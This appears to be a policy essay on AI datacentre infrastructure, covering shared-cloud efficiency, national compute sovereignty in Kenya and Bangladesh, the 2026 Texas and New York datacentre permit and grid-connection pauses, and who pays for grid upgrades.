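Cloud companies argue that sharing machines reduces waste, because customers don't all need them at once. Suppose ten government agencies each need 100 chips on average. If each buys its own, it needs another 100 to cover busy periods, which makes 2,000 chips in total. If their busy periods are unrelated, the spare capacity a shared cloud needs grows only with the square root of the number of agencies:

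100 × √10 = 316 spare chips.

The cloud could therefore serve all ten with about 1,316 chips, or 34% fewer. It would save only about 16% of the electricity, because the machines it eliminates would mostly have been idle. If all the agencies were busy at the same time, for example because their staff kept the same working hours, sharing would save very little.

Renting does not always mean sharing. Anthropic leases all of Colossus 1, so nobody else can use its idle chips unless the contract allows it. Isambard-AI is publicly owned, but thousands of researchers share it. A queue of jobs can keep such a machine busier than a commercial cloud that holds chips in reserve for sudden demand. The African Union favours regional facilities that several countries could share, which could combine public ownership with pooling.

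There is no good public comparison of utilisation in commercial clouds and state-owned AI clusters. The IEA cautions that reported savings from higher utilisation depend heavily on how inefficient the machines were originally. It also points out that efficiency can lower prices and encourage people to use more AI. So although a shared cloud may need fewer machines for the same work, its owner may use the spare capacity for new work instead of buying fewer machines.

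### Separating ownership from location

Syed and colleagues compare "sovereign" clusters on domestic grids with "outsourced" ones in Sweden and the United States. This comparison combines two separate decisions, who owns the cluster and where it is located. A foreign company's datacentre in Dhaka has the same carbon footprint as a state-owned one next door if they have the same equipment, workload and cooling. Bangladesh could also own a cluster in Sweden and get the lower emissions, although Swedish authorities would then have jurisdiction over the site.

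A datacentre's owner can still affect how efficiently it runs. A hyperscaler has more experience of cooling large sites and can spread the cost of better equipment over many of them. But publicly owned sites can be efficient too, and Isambard-AI has a PUE of about 1.06. A government could get many of a hyperscaler's efficiency benefits by specifying a low PUE and WUE when it buys or rents compute.

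Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as hard to move because its chips must work closely together, inference as moderately portable, and large batches of data analysis as highly portable. These ratings are most useful once a job has started. Before training starts, a developer can choose to run all of it in Sweden, then copy the finished model to Bangladesh and answer requests there. This would move much of the electricity use to a cleaner grid while keeping the service in Bangladesh, but the country's government would still depend on Sweden to train the next model.

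If moving computing abroad really reduces carbon dioxide emissions, everyone benefits, but the water use and pressure on the grid affect the communities near the new site. Bangladesh might therefore reduce its own water use by increasing water use in those communities.

### Kenya and the claimed trilemma

Syed and colleagues argue that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental harm and keep resources affordable for its citizens all at once. They say the UAE has pursued sovereignty at great harm to the environment, while Kenya has kept that harm low but has little compute. They describe this trade-off as a lasting physical constraint rather than a temporary engineering problem.

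The claim is almost certainly true if taken literally, because every additional server uses some energy and materials. A more useful question is whether a country can have enough compute for its needs with an acceptable environmental impact. Kenya may be able to. The model cluster needs 2.35 megawatts there, emits 1,964 tonnes a year based on the grid's average emissions, and could run many public services. The planned datacentre site at Konza, near Nairobi, had the lowest environmental risk of the 15 sites the researchers assessed.

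A frontier-scale cluster of 100,000 H100s would be much harder for Kenya to accommodate. At the same PUE, it would need about 230 megawatts of power and 1.3 billion litres of water a year. The paper describes Kenya's total generating capacity as comparable to the 5 gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. If that is right, the cluster would need nearly 5% of Kenya's capacity, and a larger share of what is available when rivers are low. Kenya would then have to build more power stations or leave less electricity for homes and industry.

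The IEA explains that a datacentre can lower electricity prices where there is spare supply, because it helps pay for existing power stations and lines, but can raise them where supply is tight, because it forces new investment. Kenya could limit any price rise for households by making the datacentre pay for the new capacity it needs or use less power at peak times.

Kenya's largest example also complicates the claim about sovereignty. Syed and colleagues describe a $1 billion geothermal datacentre under development with backing from Microsoft and G42. It could give Kenya clean compute on its own territory, but with foreign backers and probably foreign chips. The UAE also lacks full sovereignty because it depends on American operators and export permission. Neither country fully holds every power that sovereignty covers, so they differ largely in scale.

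The researchers recommend that countries with limited resources adapt small models instead of training frontier ones. They calculate that running 25,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 68,850 megawatt-hours, about 40,000 times as much as adapting a model on eight GPUs for a week. The comparison leaves out the energy someone else used to train the original model. The recommendation is still good if an existing open-weight model can do the job, because many countries can use the same model without each training their own.

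## Texas and New York: control through permits and grid connections

A government can put a cluster it buys on a clean grid. But most datacentres are private, and governments influence those mainly through the approvals companies need to build or draw power. In the summer of 2026, Texas and New York each withheld some of these approvals from large projects.

A new datacentre usually needs consent in four areas:

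- Land use: a city or county checks the plans against its zoning and building rules.
- Water: a utility agrees to supply the site, or a public agency lets it draw from a river or wells.
- Air: a state environmental agency issues permits for gas turbines and backup diesel generators.
- Grid connection: the grid operator studies whether it can serve the site and what new equipment that would take.

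Local governments face the most direct opposition to a datacentre project but may have little power to block it. Texas Tribune's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026) reports that Hood County twice rejected a moratorium after a state senator warned that the county had no authority to impose one. Hill County approved a moratorium in May, then withdrew it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt one. In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of Americans opposed building datacentres in their communities.

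### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every datacentre seeking a grid connection, and said none could go ahead until the audit was complete. He assigned the audit to the Public Utility Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project must disclose: public subsidies, power use and on-site generation, water use and cooling, measures to protect neighbours, and who owns or controls the project. Texas would refuse to connect any project that didn't comply.

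Abbott's office cited no specific statute for the pause. The strongest legal basis is probably Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that requires users of 75 megawatts or more to make disclosures and, in some circumstances, to cut their demand, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). It's less clear that the law allows an open-ended halt. The governor has influence over the utility commissioners because he appoints them, but the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, had asked the legislature in July for more authority over the industry.

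ERCOT complied the same day. It stopped giving datacentres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to start drawing power, and postponed a study of how much power it could offer the first group of large projects.

More than 1,800 projects were then waiting for a connection, about 90% of them datacentres. Together they had asked for 474 gigawatts, over five times the record peak demand of 91 gigawatts. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) dates that record to 22 July. Gleeson expects much of the requested demand never to arrive. In September ERCOT sorted the projects for its study. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, it conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in the top tier and 158 in a second tier, and excluded 373. The top tier alone amounts to almost three-quarters of the record peak.

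On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency, which handles air pollution and stormwater from construction sites, to stop issuing permits to datacentres. The agency resumed its normal reviews by 16 November, after Abbott's office reported that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how datacentres affect communities. But National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended, although some reports claimed, after the agency resumed reviews, that Texas had lifted its freeze on all 1,800 projects. Most of these projects can't operate without a grid connection.

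ERCOT is due to report by 10 December, and the commission will discuss the findings a week later. By then Abbott, who lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, will have only a few weeks left in office. Hinojosa promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

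### What Texas learned from the audit

Earlier in the year, the commission had notified 377 companies of a survey about their water and power use, and only 28 responded. The audit asked more than 250 questions, yet 95% of projects had answered by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The first figure is for companies and the second is for projects, but the difference is so large that the threat of losing a grid connection must explain much of it.

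The public may learn far less. ERCOT will publish combined results, but it needs a project's permission to release that project's answers. By 3 December, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they would agree. ERCOT has since offered to publish each project's county instead of its exact coordinates. It won't publish a list of the projects that refuse.

### New York's order

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July, and it applies to datacentres that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a note by the law firm Phillips Lytle, explains that the order counts facilities on adjoining sites as one datacentre, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing a campus into smaller parts. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, as is Empire AI, the state's academic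 computing consortium.

New York's Department of Public Service must study how datacentres affect energy demand, water use and quality, air quality and noise, and whether disadvantaged communities bear more than their share of the harm. It must also take public comments and hold a hearing. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) adds that the department must consider ways to protect other customers from the cost of serving datacentres.

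The order requires New York's Department of Environmental Conservation, which issues the permits, to hold applications that were not complete by 14 July. Projects with complete applications can proceed, and so can those that need only local approval, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The governor's press release gives a one-year limit, but the order sets no deadline, so the pause lasts until the study is finished. Some press summaries made the order sound broader than it is. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reported that it paused construction for a year and barred "state lawmakers" from approving permits. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) called it a ban.

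| Pause | What it stops | What can continue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 3 August | Power to new datacentres of 75 MW or more | Sites with their own power, and those outside ERCOT's grid, as in El Paso | No sign that it has ended |
| Texas, 21 September | State air and stormwater permits for datacentres | Sites that need no new state permit | Ended by 16 November |
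| New York, 14 July | State environmental permits for datacentres of 50 MW or more | Complete applications, and sites that need only local approval | In force |

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. It would impose a one-year pause on permits for datacentres of 20 megawatts or more, put large datacentres in a separate class for electricity prices, and require public hearings on individual projects. Hochul had not acted on the bill by 23 November and has until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

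### Who pays for a grid upgrade

A large datacentre can raise other customers' bills because a utility normally recovers the cost of new lines and substations from everyone it serves. Suppose, as an invented example, that a utility builds a $300 million connection for a 300-megawatt datacentre. With interest, this costs $30 million a year. The datacentre runs constantly and uses

300 × 8,760 = 2.63 million megawatt-hours a year,

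while all the other customers use 9 million. If the utility spreads the cost over every megawatt-hour, each one costs $2.58 more. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year then pays about $26 extra.

| Who pays | Datacentre's payment per year | Change in a household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, by electricity used | $6.8 million | +$26 |
| All customers, but the datacentre closes | Nothing | +$33 |
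| The datacentre alone | $30 million | None |
| The datacentre, which also pays $10 million towards the existing grid | $40 million | −$11 |

Regulators worry about speculative projects because of the outcome in the second row. In the last row, bills fall because the datacentre also helps to pay for the existing grid. But a datacentre that pays for its connection can still raise bills in other ways. If its demand raised the price of electricity by $5 per megawatt-hour, the same household would pay another $50 a year.

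Texas regulators have drafted a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their connection facilities. It would also set a minimum charge based on the peak demand a customer has contracted for, which a datacentre would owe even if it used much less power than planned. New York is considering upfront payments and an insurance pool. Governor Hochul had already ordered regulators to make datacentres pay more for their power or supply their own.

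### Jobs, tax and flexible demand

Developers argue that pauses drive away jobs and tax revenue. Oracle's representatives have said that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The tax argument is stronger for towns, which can gain revenue from a datacentre while the state loses it. Oracle's representatives expect Abilene to collect about $30 million a year even after a tax abatement, though rents there have risen by nearly 50%. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* puts the state's tax breaks for datacentre developers at more than $1 billion a year.

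Datacentres could also help the grid by using less power when supplies are short. If all 66.4 gigawatts in ERCOT's top tier ran during a 91-gigawatt peak, demand would reach about 157 gigawatts. Cutting the datacentres' use by a quarter for those few hours would reduce demand by nearly 17 gigawatts. This is a good argument for flexible demand if the datacentres postpone some computing, but if they switch to diesel generators instead, the grid gets the same relief while their neighbours breathe the exhaust. Illinois negotiators were still arguing over flexible demand and backup diesel in early December, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026).

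The industry doesn't oppose every pause. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, hoped the Texas audit would distinguish responsible developers from the rest. Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the legislature's bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). A short review that ends with clear rules may suit a developer better than years of local disputes. But delays are expensive, according to the Carnegie Endowment's model, so the power to delay projects gives a government considerable bargaining power even if it never refuses one.

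### Generating power on site or moving elsewhere

Texas and New York left developers different ways around their pauses. In August, Texas closed the grid to new datacentres but let them generate their own power. The September pause on air permits largely closed that route too, because gas plants need them. Developers have been able to get air permits again since November, but the grid has apparently remained closed. This gives a developer in a hurry a strong reason to burn gas on site, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2. Kern cites a Chevron plant that will power a Microsoft datacentre without using the grid.

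New York's order has the opposite effect. A large gas plant would need a permit from the department that is holding applications, but a datacentre that runs on grid power and needs no state environmental permit can go ahead.

On-site generation spares other customers the cost of a grid upgrade, but it weakens the state's control, because the state can't put pressure on a company by withholding a grid connection the company doesn't want. Texas could reduce the incentive to avoid the grid by requiring self-powered sites to answer the same questions as grid-connected ones and by setting strict emission limits in their air permits.

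Developers can also move to another state, since a datacentre in Pennsylvania can serve customers in New York. A pause in one state may therefore just move the demand for water and power to another. Relocation would become harder if more states acted, and at least 15 others are considering a ban or moratorium, but their proposals vary widely in scope. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) lists thresholds from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma and several other states. A company could also avoid a limit by building several sites, each just below it and far enough apart to count separately.

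### Can permits govern what a datacentre trains?

Neither state asks what a datacentre will compute. At the power use and speed assumed earlier, New York's 50-megawatt threshold corresponds to about 40,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days. The order therefore covers sites large enough for the training runs that New York's RAISE Act regulates, but it applies equally to sites used only to answer customers' requests or store files.

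Texas asks who owns or holds a controlling interest in a project, which may not include its tenants. In the Porto example, asking this would probably reveal the fund in Dublin and the property company, but not the start-up that was training a model.

An environmental agency that refused a permit because it feared a model's capabilities would probably lose in court, since its legal powers concern pollution and water. Hochul addressed AI safety separately from the data center order. On the day she signed the order, she also announced an office to begin implementing the RAISE Act, including a way for developers to report safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

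A legislature could make AI duties a condition of receiving grid power. For example, it could require large sites to name their main tenants and keep records of large computing jobs for the office that oversees AI. The draft Texas contract already lets ERCOT and commission staff audit what large users disclose about energy and water, so regular reporting after a site opens would not be new. Continuing duties would matter more for AI than a check before construction, because a datacentre's tenants and workloads can change many times after it is connected. Developers could still train in a state without such rules, so this approach would work much better as federal law.
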